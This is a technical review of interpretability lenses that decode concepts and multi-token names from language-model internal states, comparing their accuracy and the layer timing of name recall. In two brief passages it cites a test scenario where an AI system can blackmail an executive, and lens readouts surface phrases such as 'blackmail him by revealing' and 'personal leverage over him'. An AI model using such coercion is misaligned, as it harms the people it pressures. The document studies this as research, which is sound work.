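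To compare the lenses on a larger scale, they assembled six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected output. For each prompt, they chose one position and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of values of $k$.

The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and word associations, and large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing from the association and poetry prompts, where the next token at the chosen position was a period or a line break.

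The order reversed for agreement with the model's next-token output. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage of the J-lens, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the steps leading to it. Their interventions on the model also support this view.

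The concept test puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage by design, because the test rewards finding tokens that the model is not about to write. A study of names looks for tokens that the model does write, which the tuned lens is trained to predict. However, the lens may rank "City" first at a layer where the model itself has not yet computed that prediction.

For factual questions, the J-lens's modest margin over the logit lens on multi-hop prompts is probably the most useful number in the comparison. The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it cannot learn a shortcut, yet it recovers unstated facts almost as well as the J-lens when all layers are counted together. However, it recovers them in later layers, so a late first-crossing layer under the logit lens may reflect its difficulty decoding the coordinates used in earlier layers.

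A good score on one of these tests does not require a bad score on the other. Besides counting the combinations of layer and position that show a concept, Yan and colleagues measured next-token agreement for their variants of the J-lens in Qwen3-8B. They counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the end, ranked the true next token first:

| Version of the J-lens | Layers agreeing with the next token | Combinations showing the concept |
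|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% of position pairs only | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Without same-position effects | 0.63 | 15.0 |

The two scores rose and fell together here, so the opposite orders in Claude may come from how the tuned lens is trained rather than from any general conflict between the two goals.

The first column also shows why one can't simply rerun the fact-recall study with a J-lens. On average, the J-lens's top token matches the actual next token for only about one layer before the end. (The average includes positions where the model is wrong, which count as zero.) Most answer tokens would therefore seem to settle in the last layer or two, and that alone might erase the differences between first, second and third tokens.

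The J-lens also has errors. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda expects false positives because averaging derivatives over ordinary text gives only a noisy direction for each concept. He considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Scoring the J-lens on GPT-2

The outcome of an informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium depended on the choice of test. The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. By this measure, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not help.

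The replication presented this as evidence against the J-lens, but Gurnee and colleagues report the same order for Claude on next-token agreement. The replication also did not test whether either lens recovers unspoken concepts. Its finding that the J-lens gave lower probability to the tokens one to five places further on is harder to discount, because the J-lens is built to take later positions into account. Still, GPT-2 may be an unfavorable case for the J-lens, since the logit lens works unusually well on it. Predicting upcoming words in ordinary text is also a different task from recovering a concept the model needs.

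The replication's checks on token frequency are more relevant to trajectories. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed score to each token, which tends to be higher for common tokens (correlation with log frequency 0.66). Without this score, the median rank of the next token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. So even a lens with no training of its own can produce good ranks because it favors common tokens.

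The replication also included a test that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix. This reduced lens beat the logit lens on next-token rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. A lens can therefore score better on next-token rank while revealing almost nothing about the prompt.

### A check that uses no lens

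Gupta and colleagues ran one test of timing that does not depend on decoding. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, and separately asked them to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative. They then copied the state at the answering position from a sentiment run into a multiple-choice run at the same layer.

When the state was copied at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When it was copied at some middle layer or later, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks.

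In Llama3-8B the two did not match, and the lens showed the transition too late. Its top tokens for the sentiment task still included "neutral", which was not an option, and lowercase letters sometimes replaced the correct ones.

This test supports the tuned lens in the middle layers of Pythia, because it shows that the state determines the kind of answer from about the layer where the lens suggests it does. It doesn't show when the state determines a particular token. The lens could use information about the kind of answer to predict a specific token before the model has computed it, and the test can't rule that out.

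### Layers 12, 20 and 27 in Pythia

In Pythia-6.9B, the average layers for the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers are 27, 20 and 12, which are 84%, 63% and 38% of the way through the model.

The average of layer 12 for third tokens is the result most likely to reflect the lens rather than the model. It lies just past the layers where the output of Claude's tuned lens didn't depend on its input, and at the depth where that lens began to decode "red". A fixed preference for common tokens could explain third tokens such as "of" or a period, though not "City", which is much less frequent. The first-crossing layer is the first layer where a token ranks first, even if it does so by chance. Hypothetically, if a fifth of the third tokens ranked first from layer 1 by default, the rest would average about layer 15.

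The larger worry for "City" is that the lens supplies the association. The state at "York" still contains strong traces of the word "York", and a trained matrix can learn that "City" often follows it. The model may also make this association in its early layers, and then the readout would be right. Comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens at layer 12 would help distinguish these cases. If the logit lens also ranks "City" highly, the model's own layers have probably added it to the state. A low rank would be ambiguous, since the logit lens often fails at this depth.

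The second-token reading, at layer 20, is more reliable. In Claude, the logit lens starts to give useful readings at around this depth and its readouts move closer to the J-lens's, so one could check the tuned lens against either. The tuned lens still disagrees with both there because it continues to show the eventual output, so "York" may appear too early by an unknown number of layers. Separately, the first-token and second-token averages are based on different sets of facts, which changing the lens would not fix.

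The first token's late appearance, at layer 27, is the part of the trajectory that is hardest to attribute to the lens. Training a lens to predict the model's output pushes it to rank "New" first as early as possible. If "New" still doesn't rank first until five layers before the end, a single linear map probably can't extract the answer from earlier states at that position.

Common tokens can still delay the layer at which the answer's first token reaches the threshold rank. After "is located in", the added vector may keep "the" in first place while "New" already ranks second. A threshold of rank 10 would be less sensitive to this than a threshold of rank 1. Ranking only plausible places against one another would also reduce the effect.

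One distortion makes third tokens appear at earlier layers and the other makes first tokens appear at later layers, so both widen the gap between them. The lens is therefore more likely to have made the published 15-layer gap too large than too small.

It is uncertain how far the finding about the bias term applies here, because it comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model with a different tuned lens. The lens for Pythia-6.9B may not start using its input at the same relative depth, and there is some evidence that it starts earlier. In Pythia's early layers, the top-1 match rate was much higher for third tokens than for first tokens, and a fixed guess could produce that difference only if many third tokens were very common. Belrose and colleagues have released the Pythia lenses, so anyone can remove the added vectors, repeat the first-layer count and see how many of the frequent tokens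 remain.

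## Reading a whole name from a single state

The fact-recall study decoded each token of a name from a different state. Testing whether the state at "in" already contains "New York City" requires a method that decodes several tokens from one vector. These methods usually also give the decoder other information, such as the earlier tokens of the name, the original prompt or a list of names to choose from. Each of these can supply part of the answer without the state.

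### Fragments and sums

A token lens compares the state with one direction per vocabulary token, so a word that spans several tokens has no direction of its own. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model must identify photosynthesis before it can answer, and the closest J-lens entry is "phot". In another, an AI system has the chance to blackmail an executive, and the top entries include "black" and "ext". A reader who knows the context can complete these fragments, but "black" could also begin "black hole" or name the color.

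Researchers can't easily adapt the J-lens to use the derivative of a whole name's probability. That probability is a product of one factor per token, and computing each later factor requires the earlier tokens to be in the text. A researcher would therefore have to choose a name, such as "New York City", in advance.

Another idea is to add the directions of the individual tokens. Addition ignores order, so as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out, "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. If $d(w)$ is the direction for token $w$ and $h$ is the state, the combined score is also just the sum of the separate scores:

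$$\langle d(\text{black}) + d(\text{hole}),\, h\rangle = \langle d(\text{black}),\, h\rangle + \langle d(\text{hole}),\, h\rangle.$$

In an invented example, a state about coffee scores 9 for "black" and 1 for "hole", while a state about astronomy scores 5 for each. Both give "black hole" a total of 10, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the scores of a word's tokens on 126 prompts whose unstated concept had one to four tokens. The J-lens found concepts less often the more tokens they had, and averaging did not help.

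### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to decode tokens that a model had not yet written. In their example, which is close to the running one, GPT-J-6B reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the decoder has to recover "York" from the state at "in", one step before the model would normally compute it.

They compared several decoders. Linear maps predict the later token from the state alone, much as a tuned lens predicts the next token. The other decoders insert the state into a second run of the model. With a fixed prompt, the input to the second run is a generic request such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the inserted state replaces the state at the request's last token, at the same layer. With a learned prompt, ten trained vectors replace the request, with a separate set for each layer.

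The test used 1,000 positions from the Pile, a large collection of text on which GPT-J was trained. At each of them GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle of the 28-layer model, where it recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time. Pal and colleagues report results at layer 14 separately for short and long tokens. Weighting these by how common each kind is gives the following approximate overall rates:

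| Decoder | What it receives | Correct on the token after next |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | the state | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | the state and the correct next token | 20% |
| Learned prompt | the state and the correct next token | 49% |
| Table of common token pairs | the correct next token | 20% |

The middle column matters for interpreting the 49% because both prompt methods use teacher forcing, so "New" is already in the text when the decoder has to produce "York". The fixed prompt does no better than a table of which token usually follows which. The learned prompt does far better, but GPT-J can continue a phrase better than such a table even without the inserted state. Running the same learned prompt with a state from an unrelated text would show how much of the 29-point advantage depends on the state.

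The linear maps receive no tokens, so their 25% is easier to interpret. Some of it could still come from common token pairs, since a map can learn that states leading to "New" are often followed by "York". The token-pair table gives a rough idea of how accurate predictions from such associations can be, and the linear maps score only about five points higher.

Names were no easier to predict than other text. On multi-token names, the learned prompt was right 44%, 42% and 37% of the time for tokens one, two and three steps beyond the next token, which Pal and colleagues describe as similar to or slightly below the results for all tokens. Accuracy depended much more on the model's confidence, rising from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. A state may therefore contain more information about later tokens wherever the text is predictable, whether or not the text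 includes a name.

Decoding four tokens from each state shows how an answer changes with depth. In "Marty McFly from", the states at "from" first decode to places such as Australia, then to phrases about a movie, and at layer 25 to "Back to the Future". The early readings fit what usually follows "from", and the later ones fit the character.

### Patchscopes

Future Lens trains its best prompt, whereas *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts written to elicit particular information as free text. The model first processes the source text, and the researcher saves one state. The model then processes a second prompt that contains a placeholder, and the researcher replaces the placeholder's state at a chosen layer with the saved one. From there the model runs as usual and generates a continuation. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state goes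 straight to the last layer.

To see how a model puts a name together, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt containing three names with short descriptions, followed by the placeholder "x". The source text was a name on its own, and they saved the state at its last token. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B (an open chat model) gave these descriptions, paraphrased here:

| Layer of the saved state | Description |
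|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage |

Descriptions decoded from the early-layer states at "Wales" cover little more than that word, while those from later layers also reflect the words before it. The full name is already in the input here. Across 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers or so, and they were much worse for obscure subjects.

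The layer at which Diana appears is less certain than the table suggests. The second run can add information after the insertion, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Diana's dates were not in the source text, so they must have come from the model's parameters during one of the two runs. A state that contained only "Princess of Wales" might also lead the model to write about Diana, the best-known holder of the title.

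The same uncertainty applies to names that the source text does not contain. In a test on GPT-J, the second prompt was a phrase such as "The largest city in x", and the saved state came from the last token of "United States". If the model then writes "New York City", the state may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the country and the model looked up the city during the second run. On questions about which person runs a company, the method found the right name 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a trained classifier. That test used a generous standard, counting an answer as correct if any choice of insertion layer produced it within 20 tokens.

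Word associations can also override what the state contains. Gong and colleagues attribute this finding to *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), by a separate group led by Xilin Gong. In an invented example, a text describes a blue banana, but the model might describe the saved state as yellow. The risk is probably greatest for famous names, whose parts have strong associations, so a fluent description of New York City is weak evidence that the state specified that city.

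### What the last token of a name retains

A state could represent a name either as a list of its tokens or as a single item that the model can later spell out. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested for a list of tokens. They trained linear classifiers on the states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. For example, one classifier might have to recover "Star" from the state at "Wars".

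On most text, the classifiers could still identify nearby earlier tokens after the first layers. At the last token of a name, their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at "Star", which came partway through a name. It did drop at the last tokens of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern".

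Feucht and colleagues conclude that early layers replace information about the parts with a representation of the whole. But a drop in a linear classifier's accuracy only shows that the parts became harder to read in the form the classifier had learned, and a different decoder might still recover them. The drop is also a poor way to find individual names. When Feucht and colleagues used it to split 500 Wikipedia articles into units, about 45% of the multi-token units for Llama-2-7B were names or multi-token words, but the units included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the units were names or multi-token words.

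The Entity Lens of Morand and colleagues tests whether the model can spell the name out again. It gives the model just two input vectors, the state from the name's last token and a trained vector that prompts the model to write the name. Each layer has its own trained vector, which is the same for all names, so the vector cannot store the spelling of any particular name. The rest of the model stays frozen.

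The best models, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, regenerated up to about 65% of names exactly, with the highest rates in the middle layers. Single-token names made up 13% of the total. Even if Pythia got all of those right, its rate on multi-token names would still be about 60%.

For comparison, Morand and colleagues trained new vectors to regenerate arbitrary three-token sequences from the same texts. Phi-2 regenerated only 9% of them, so the method does not simply recover whichever tokens came before. Part of the difference may come from guessing. A model that recovers only "tower" has a fair chance of writing "Eiffel tower", but the first two tokens of an arbitrary sequence are much harder to guess from its last word.

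A name's frequency in the Pile affected the results more than its length in tokens. This is consistent with the model learning each name as a single item through repetition, but also with guessing, which works best for common names. Given the original text as well as the state, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names, compared with 64% from the state alone. With the text, it reproduced only 19% of arbitrary sequences, although it could have copied them.

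The early loss of a name's separate words is compatible with the later recovery of the full name. The state at "Wars" may identify the films in a way that lets the model regenerate both words, even though a linear classifier no longer finds "Star" in it. This remains an inference because the two studies used different models. Both studies decode names the model has already read, so neither tests whether a state can contain a name before its first token is in the text.

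### Template and oracle lenses

The template lens of Gurnee and colleagues gives a word or phrase a direction of its own, based on the states that come just before it. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word and stop before it. The model being studied reads them, and the researchers average its states at the final position. If $\mu_w$ is this average for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, the template at a given layer is

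$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. To decode a state, one projects it onto every template and ranks the words by the result.

Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages share. The inverse covariance gives less weight to components that vary widely regardless of the next word. Suppose that states have two independent components with variances of 100 and 1, and that passages leading to "photosynthesis" differ from the average by 5 in the first and 1 in the second. Leaving out $\lambda$, the template is (0.05, 1). It weights the second component 20 times as heavily as the first, because the shift of 1 is a full standard deviation, while the shift of 5 is only half of one.

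The template is also related to the J-lens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model continues with $w$ from state $x$. Under the same Gaussian assumption that would make the J-lens a regression, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)] = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]\;\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

with $\mu_w$ as the average state weighted by the probability of $w$. The left side is an average derivative, as in the J-lens, and the right side points in the direction of the template. Gurnee and colleagues offer this only as motivation, because real states do not meet the assumption.

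On the photosynthesis prompt, the template lens ranked the full word first. On the 126 prompts with concepts of different lengths, its success rate stayed roughly constant as concept length increased from one token to four, while the J-lens's fell. The two lenses had comparable success rates on single-token concepts. The tested concepts appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, so this test is closer than the Entity Lens test to reading "New York City" from the state at "in".

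Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the steps leading to it. A few words also rank high on many unrelated texts, and the researchers remove them. At the last layer, where the model is about to output a word, the template lens ranks the actual next word among its top ten only 67% of the time. The biggest practical limit is that the readout can only show phrases from a prepared list, because each phrase needs its own passages and a few hundred runs of the model.

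The oracle lens removes the need for a list by training two more models. The reconstructor predicts the template for any phrase from its text alone. The oracle receives a state and proposes a set of phrases. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' templates is closer to the original state. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage so that the two models don't develop a code that doesn't match the phrases' ordinary meanings.

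In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the states, after the states were rescaled to equalize their components. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". In buggy code, they included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake.

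At most positions, the phrases look like continuations of the text. At punctuation marks and line breaks, they are more often comments on the situation, even though the model's actual continuations there contain no such comments. The examples show that a phrase can be more informative than a fragment, but the 31% measures how well a whole set of phrases rebuilds the state, not whether any one phrase is correct.

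### Concept Lens: finding "black hole"

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens also aims to avoid a fixed list, but without training new models. It proposes names, then checks each one against the state. In their main example, they ask Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole, which the prompt does not name.

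The first stage starts from an ordinary token lens. At layer 24 of 32, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The method takes up to 60 tokens from the top 100 and treats each as the possible start of a name. To extend "black", it gives the model the original prompt again, then a sentence about the concept that a model reading the prompt will think of, and then "black". The model's likely next tokens include "hole". Each name can have up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 names per layer.

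The second stage ignores how likely the model found each name. It places "black hole" in a fixed text that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method records the states at the words about Paris. The name is the only part of this text that ever changes, so any difference between these states and their usual values must come from the name. With $h_t(C)$ as the state at position $t$ for name $C$, and $\mu_t$ as the average state there over 300 calibration words, the name's direction is

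$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big).$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger at positions where the states of single-token words more closely match those words' known J-lens directions. "Hole black" contains the same tokens in a different order, so it would generally produce different states and a different direction.

Finally, the method applies the J-lens matrix to this direction and to the original state $h$, and compares the results:

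$$\text{score}(C) \;\propto\; \cos\big(\mathrm{Norm}(J v_C),\; \mathrm{Norm}(J h)\big).$$

When $v_C$ comes from another layer, the method first finds a vector at the state's own layer with nearly the same J-lens effect. It scores the proposed names and every vocabulary token on the same scale, and in the example "black hole" ranks above all the others, including "black" and "hole".

Gong and colleagues tested the second stage separately by splitting words that are normally single tokens, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They derived a direction from the two pieces and checked which of 500 J-lens directions it matched best. The best match was the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the directions of the two pieces. This is good evidence that the Paris text yields a direction for the whole word. But because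 the text in this test already contains the word, the result doesn't show that the method can find a name in a state.

### How often Concept Lens finds the concept

The main test used 2,400 prompts like the one about the black hole, each with an unstated concept of two to four tokens. About 38% of the prompts concerned people, places or organizations, and the rest covered other subjects, including abstract ideas, diseases and materials. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept in its top ten at any layer within a wide range fixed in advance. The right half of the table gives the results when the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates:

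| Model | J-lens version | R-lens version | Template lens | J-lens version, target supplied | R-lens version, target supplied | Template lens, target supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 90.6% | 78.6% |
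| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Average | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |

The template lens averages only 21.7%, largely because its list is missing most of the concepts. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 phrases, three times the original number, but these included only 25.7% of the concepts. When a concept was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten 77% to 91% of the time.

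The comparison is uneven even when the target is supplied. Concept Lens then ranks the correct concept against at most 25 other phrases at each layer, while the template lens ranks it against 38,400. Both also rank it against the full token vocabulary. Some of the difference between 89% and 74% may therefore reflect the number of competing phrases rather than better directions.

Counting the best layer also raises the rates, because each concept has many chances to be found across the 26 layers covered in Llama-3.1-8B or the 52 in Qwen3.6-27B. Chance can't explain the results, since randomly shuffled rankings succeeded less than 0.1% of the time without the target supplied. However, a figure of 54.5% does not mean that a typical middle state reveals the concept. At layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens version found 1.1% of the concepts and the R-lens version found 2.8%. A public version of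 the oracle lens mentioned 2.2% when applied to the same states. Layer 44 was an unfavorable place to look, because the first tokens of the concepts become readable in that model mainly around layers 50 to 60.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Gong and colleagues rephrased 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, all ending with a request for only the answer. The J-lens version still found 31% to 56% of the concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but at most 4% in Qwen3-14B. They suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept when asked this way. Alternatively, the concept may be present at a position or in a form that the method misses.

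### The prompt's share and the state's share

The first stage of Concept Lens shows the model the original prompt, and a model that reads about gravity trapping light can name a black hole without access to the saved state. Gong and colleagues tested this by leaving out the lens's first-token clues and letting the model propose concepts from the prompt alone. The average success rate of the R-lens version fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%, and in Qwen3.6-27B it rose from 40.3% to 52.8%. So any evidence about the state has to come from the scores, not from the presence of "black hole" among the candidates.

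Even a good ranking is not enough, because the text alone can produce one. Gong and colleagues compared the state-based score with the probability of the phrase as a continuation of the text, using cases where the model had proposed the right concept without clues. The state-based score ranked the concept in the top ten in 85% to 98% of cases, compared with 71% to 88% for the text probability. However, the state-based score used the best of many layers, while the text probability gave only one ranking.

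Swapping the states between prompts gives clearer evidence. The benchmark pairs prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. The researchers merged the candidates from both prompts into one list of at most 50 and kept their directions fixed. A concept ranked in the top ten of this list in 61% to 88% of cases with the state from its own prompt, but in only 1% to 11% with the state from the other prompt. The prompts, candidates and directions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the state.

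The scores could still reflect something less specific than a name. A state that contains "gravity", "light" and "astronomy" would probably give "black hole" a higher score than a concept from an unrelated prompt, even if the model had not yet identified the object. A stricter test would compare "black hole" with close alternatives such as "neutron star". The merged lists probably contain some of these, because the model generated them from the same description. The right concept came first in these lists in only 5% to 13% of cases, so at the layers tested the method usually produced a shortlist rather than identifying the concept.

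Another control used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. To succeed on a pair, a method had to rank the right concept above the other for both prompts, which random guessing would do for about nine pairs. Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Averaging the token directions succeeded on 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for Concept Lens, but on only seven in each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. The Concept Lens directions therefore carry information beyond the first token, although averaging the token directions sometimes captures much of it.

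Gong and colleagues also used the directions to change models' answers, which tests the directions' role in the computation more directly than a ranking can. Their readout benchmark covers concepts on the way to an answer, so the target in the example was "black hole", not "event horizon", which the model was about to write. For the Statue of Liberty prompt, Concept Lens would first need "New" to be among the J-lens's top 100 tokens at "in". The model could then add "York City" from the prompt and its own knowledge, and only the score would indicate whether the state matched "New York City" better than "New Jersey".

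## Why the first token of a name appears latest

In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reaches the top rank about 15 layers later than the third, on average. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that starting a name is the hardest part of recalling it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The later tokens of a name reach the top rank at earlier layers than the first token does.
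2. The layer at which a token reaches the top rank measures how much computation the model needs to produce it.
3. Choosing the first token therefore takes the most computation.

They call the later tokens "conditionally easier" once the first is in place, and chose the first-crossing layer to measure the minimum computation for each token. The published averages support the opening premise well for third tokens, but for second tokens the unequal samples could account for the whole gap. The premise about computation needs more scrutiny.

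### What a layer number measures

A layer number counts only the layers at one position. When the model writes its own answer, all 32 layers at "in" contribute to choosing "New", which then becomes input to the next pass. When "City" ranks first at layer 12, it can therefore depend on 76 layers in sequence: 32 at "in", 32 at "New" and 12 at "York". So layer 12 measures at most the extra computation that "City" needs once "New York" is in the text. Under teacher forcing, "New York" comes from the answer key rather than from the model's own computation.

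The layer at which an answer appears also depends on training. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on their family-relation puzzles, either by changing all the weights or by making small adjustments to the attention blocks. Both versions learned to solve puzzles of the lengths used in training. But for the same puzzles, the logit lens showed family relations at much earlier layers in the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones. These models also solved harder puzzles at later layers than easy ones, while the models with adjusted attention solved all of them at similar layers. Among models without this fine-tuning, a few of the larger ones started to get easy puzzles right several layers before hard ones, but most of the smaller ones did not.

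Other studies find no link between difficulty and depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that models did not rely on deeper layers for questions with more reasoning steps. Some of these questions came from MQuAKE, the dataset that Gupta and colleagues used. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same for three tests that range from everyday language to competition mathematics. But Curth and colleagues point out that both studies average over the tokens of each answer. An average over "New", "York" and "City" would hide any differences among them, so these results are weaker evidence about what happens within a name.

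Code generation can show a similar order without any recall of facts. *LayerSkip* (2024) decoded a 32-layer Llama model at every layer as it wrote code. The word "for", which opened a loop, became the top token only at layer 32. Three tokens later, "range" already ranked first at layer 7, lost that rank between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. *LayerSkip* presents "for" as an easy token that takes too many layers, but it may be harder to predict than it looks because a line of code can begin in many ways.

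A token can also appear late because the information it depends on arrives late. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that information about the relation, such as "is located in", starts to control the output from the final position 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity, such as the statue. This gap was 31% to 44% of the models' depth. Entity information was available at its own position from the earliest layers, but it had to reach the final position before it could affect the output. "New" may therefore appear late at "in" even if it is easy to choose once the entity information arrives. But single-token answers depend on the same transfer and appear around layer 15 in Pythia, so the transfer alone can't explain why the first tokens of longer names appear about ten layers later.

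Copying states between runs would give a better estimate of the depth a token needs, because it tests when a state is sufficient for the model rather than for a lens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used this approach on words split into several tokens. It looked for the layer after which the last token's state contained most of what the model needed to recover the word's usual representation. A third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one. For three-token words that differed only in their first token, layer 5 was enough. The model was reading these words, so the results do not show how many layers it needs to write "City". But if names behave similarly, the model can combine "New" and "York" well before layer 12.

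### Four explanations for the order

At least four explanations fit the published order, and more than one may be true.

Later tokens of a name may appear in earlier layers because the text already written leaves few ways to continue. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to New York City, 0.3 to Los Angeles, 0.2 to Chicago and 0.2 to New Orleans. The first token is then "New" with a probability of 0.5, "Los" with 0.3 or "Chicago" with 0.2. The entropy of this distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, is 1.03 nats. After "New", the next token is "York" with a probability of 0.6 or "Orleans" with 0.4, and the entropy falls to 0.67 nats. After "New York", almost no uncertainty remains. If this explanation is right, the order should reverse for names whose first token is easier to predict than the next. For example, a question about a Californian city named after a saint makes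 "San" very likely but leaves many options for the token after it.

A word can appear late even when it is the only plausible option. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied idioms with a single plausible ending, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". When GPT-2 Large completed these idioms correctly, the last word didn't get near the top rank until about layer 20 of 36, on average. In the earliest layers, it ranked lower than the words the model predicted in other text. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers promote word pairs that are common in other text, while an idiom's ending depends on the whole phrase.

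A model may predict "York" after "New" simply because the two words often occur together, without recalling any fact about the statue. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest part of a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to match word-pair statistics closely (correlation 0.96). The first layer's MLP block held the largest share of these weights. A model could therefore predict "York" from "New" alone after a layer or two. In Pythia-6.9B, second tokens appear around layer 20 and third tokens around layer 12, so predicting most of them probably takes more than the preceding word. Many could still be completions of longer familiar phrases.

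**Read-back.** The model may retrieve the whole name at "in" and take the remaining tokens from there later. Its structure limits when this can happen. At the position of "New", the attention block in layer 20 can read states at "in" only from layer 19 or below. If "York" appears at layer 20, any help from "in" must come from a state at least eight layers below the one where "New" first ranks first. For "City", which appears at layer 12, the state must be from layer 11 or below, a distance of at least 16 layers. So the model can't settle on the name at layer 27 and then use that state to produce "City" by layer 12. (The numbers are averages over different facts, so the limits for a particular name will differ.)

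Read-back remains possible if the middle layers at "in" already contain the later tokens in a form that the tuned lens does not rank highly. The Future Lens results offer some support, since middle-layer states were the best source for predicting the token after next. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top, though they tested only ten mathematics problems. If names behave the same way, most of the information that later tokens take from earlier positions comes from the first half of the layers. Later tokens could also use the state at "Liberty" without using anything retrieved at "in".

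The averages for each position may cover different facts, or tokens that differ in difficulty for reasons other than position. Names often end in common words such as "City", "University" or "States", which may appear at early layers wherever they occur. If this is the whole explanation, the gap should disappear when the average for each position uses the same names and the tokens are equally common.

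A separate control can distinguish each pair of explanations:

| Explanations | Control | Results that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Few continuations or read-back | Use city names that share a first token, such as New York, New Orleans and New Delhi | Few continuations: second tokens appear late, because several cities fit. Read-back: they appear early. |
| Few continuations or word pairs | Ask for a country, so that "New" leaves only "Zealand" | Few continuations: "Zealand" appears early. Word pairs: "York" outranks it in early layers, as in other text. |
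| Few continuations or different items | Follow every token of the same names, including names that are easy to start and hard to continue | Few continuations: the order reverses for those names. Different items: no consistent order remains. |
| Read-back or word pairs | Put the same name in a list of random words | Read-back: "York" appears later than in a factual prompt. Word pairs: it appears at the same layer. |
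| Read-back or different items | With "New" in the text, replace the states at "in" with those from a prompt about New Orleans | Read-back: "York" loses ground to "Orleans". Different items: nothing changes. |
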